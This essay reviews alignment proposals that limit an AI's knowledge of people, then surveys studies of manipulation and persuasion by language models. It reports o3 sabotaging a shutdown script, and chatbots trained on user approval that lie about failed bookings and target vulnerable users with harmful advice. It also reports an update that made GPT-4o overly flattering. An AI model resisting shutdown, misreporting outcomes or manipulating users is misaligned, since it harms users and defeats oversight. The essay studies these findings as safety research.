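Shah also doubted that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people, because if its goals required more resources, it would have a reason to learn about them and could do so quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever, and neither he nor Shah thought the approach was likely to work. Garrabrant still wanted people to investigate it because he was pessimistic about the alternatives and few researchers were working on it. Shah thought human oversight was far more likely to succeed. Their disagreement was largely about how well people will be able to oversee systems that understand them.

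### Five ways to need less knowledge of people

One proposal is to limit a system's side effects without listing everything people would mind. A method called attainable utility preservation does this by penalising actions that change what the system could achieve if it had other goals:

score = task reward − λ × average change in ability to reach other goals

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 points by a short route that breaks a vase, or 9 points by a longer route that doesn't. The short route changes the robot's ability to reach other goals by 3, because the robot can no longer do anything with the vase. The longer route changes it by 0.5. If λ is 1, the short route scores 7 and the longer route scores 8.5, so the robot takes the longer route, although nobody has told it that people value vases.

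Alexander Turner and colleagues tested this in 2020 in large simulated worlds of cells that live, die and spread. Even when the "other goal" was a single one generated at random, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. The penalty itself needs no model of people, but it doesn't distinguish side effects people dislike from ones they want, so it might discourage a gardening robot from pulling up weeds as well as roses. Kumar and Garrabrant add that side-effect limits make most sense for agents that act in the real world, which will probably need to model people anyway.

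Another option is to build systems only for narrow technical tasks. The most successful example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on protein sequences and structures. In a 2020 competition, its predictions of how proteins fold were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold doesn't need a model of what biologists believe, because the biologists choose the proteins and decide what to do with the results.

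Engineers can also state a safety requirement in mathematics and prove that a system meets it. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked prototype neural networks for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. They proved that the networks met some requirements for every input within a given range, and found inputs that violated others. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to much more powerful AI, using a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of its acceptable effects. Engineers don't need to model people to write a rule against turning towards another aircraft, but they do to write one against misleading a user, because whether a statement misleads her depends on what she already believes.

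A fourth proposal is to build systems that accept correction and shutdown. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some standard learning methods can keep interruptions from affecting what a system learns, so that it doesn't learn to prevent them. This requires no model of the person who interrupts, unlike Russell's uncertain machine, which accepts shutdown because the person probably has a good reason for it.

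Neither result guarantees that a language model will accept shutdown. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 that would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability that each answer is right. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk that another AI agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that risk was too high.

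This proposal tries to remove an AI's motive for manipulating people, but not the knowledge needed to do it. A Scientist AI that learned from human writing would have to explain why people write what they do. If a politician claimed that crime had fallen, it should conclude that he said so, and then work out whether it was true. Developers would also have to make sure that it reports its own conclusions, not what people would believe, as a human simulator does. The 2025 paper argues for the design but doesn't test a complete system.

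### Learning which users to manipulate

Recent experiments show how easily training on approval can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small chatbot that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on ratings from language models simulating users. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

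In another setting, users talked about problems such as gambling, and some gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their worst impulses. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent, so the chatbot might have relied on its knowledge of gullible people. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions in which half the users were vulnerable and the profiles revealed less. In one, the profiles differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, so the chatbot had to work out who was vulnerable by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with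 vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

The chatbot needed only a sign of who would reward bad advice. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about training on approval, but it weakens the case for keeping psychology out of a system as a remedy. If people who like red were more likely to reward bad advice, a chatbot with no model of gullibility could still learn to mislead them.

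The remedies the researchers tried were unreliable. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot largely stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but began talking users out of booking. Extra safety training made chatbots score better on standard tests but hardly reduced the harm in conversations about gambling and similar problems.

Real users may not respond like simulated ones, and no real booking tool fails every time. But OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

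### Out-persuading experts

Systems can also change people's minds without any training on the people they talk to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

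The researchers took care to give the human experts a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
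| 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

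Five to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so human persuaders might do better against an AI if they were trusted friends or spoke face to face.

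### Persuasion without a model of the listener

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

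Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and people mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This is a correlation, and the limit changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of claims. The researchers therefore can't say exactly why more claims persuade people, but none of the likely reasons requires the AI to know much about the person it is talking to.

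Other evidence supports this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, gave models information about the people they were persuading, such as their existing views and the reasons for them. This made the models slightly more persuasive, but the gain was small compared with those from larger models and further training.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts to reveal depended on what the target already knew and wanted. The persuader could see this information in one version of the task and had to find it out by asking in the other.

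When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 succeeded 65% of the time if it could see what the target knew and wanted, but only 6% if it had to ask. People succeeded 22% of the time when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. o3 tended to reveal many facts after asking few questions.

The researchers then had people play the target, with assigned preferences. Now o3 succeeded 51% of the time even when it had to ask what the target knew and wanted, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though the difference was not statistically significant. When persuaders could see this information, o3's lead was significant. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their beliefs, perhaps because people volunteer information and respond to rhetoric. Their test might also have measured other weaknesses, such as difficulty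 planning over several steps, and newer models may do better.

These systems persuaded people without an explicit model of people built in by their designers. But they had all learned from human writing, so this doesn't show that a system with no knowledge of people could persuade them.

### What avoidance can still achieve

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that developers might steer AI towards training that reveals little about people, such as practice in artificial worlds. Leading models now train on enormous amounts of human text, so developers can no longer keep general assistants from learning about people. Removing a component designed to track users' beliefs would leave the tacit knowledge of people gained from that text, while removing the part that people could inspect most easily.

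Developers can still use narrow systems where those are enough. A laboratory that wants to predict protein structures doesn't need a system that can also converse with its staff. Developers may be able to split some larger projects in a similar way, so that a technical system does the calculations and people or a separate assistant handle everything that involves human wishes.

Developers can also withhold information about particular people. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in ordinary preference training usually has no information about the individual judge, so it can learn only tricks that work on judges in general. If a model stores information about its users, it can learn tricks that work on a particular user. Developers could therefore keep users' ratings out of training, or at least keep users' profiles away from any model trained on those ratings.

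Audits can be partly independent even when the system knows people well. The city's developers could check a transport plan against simulated passenger journeys as well as their own impressions, and keep some of those checks out of training so the system can't learn to pass them. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages could also reduce its advantage in persuasion, though it would make the AI less useful to people who want quick, thorough answers.

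These measures reduce how much a system knows about its judges, or how much it can gain from that knowledge. They work best when someone has already turned what people want into a task that a machine can check. For open-ended work, none of the five proposals offers a tested way to serve people safely without representing what they think, so the argument for avoiding such representations does not refute the weak claim.
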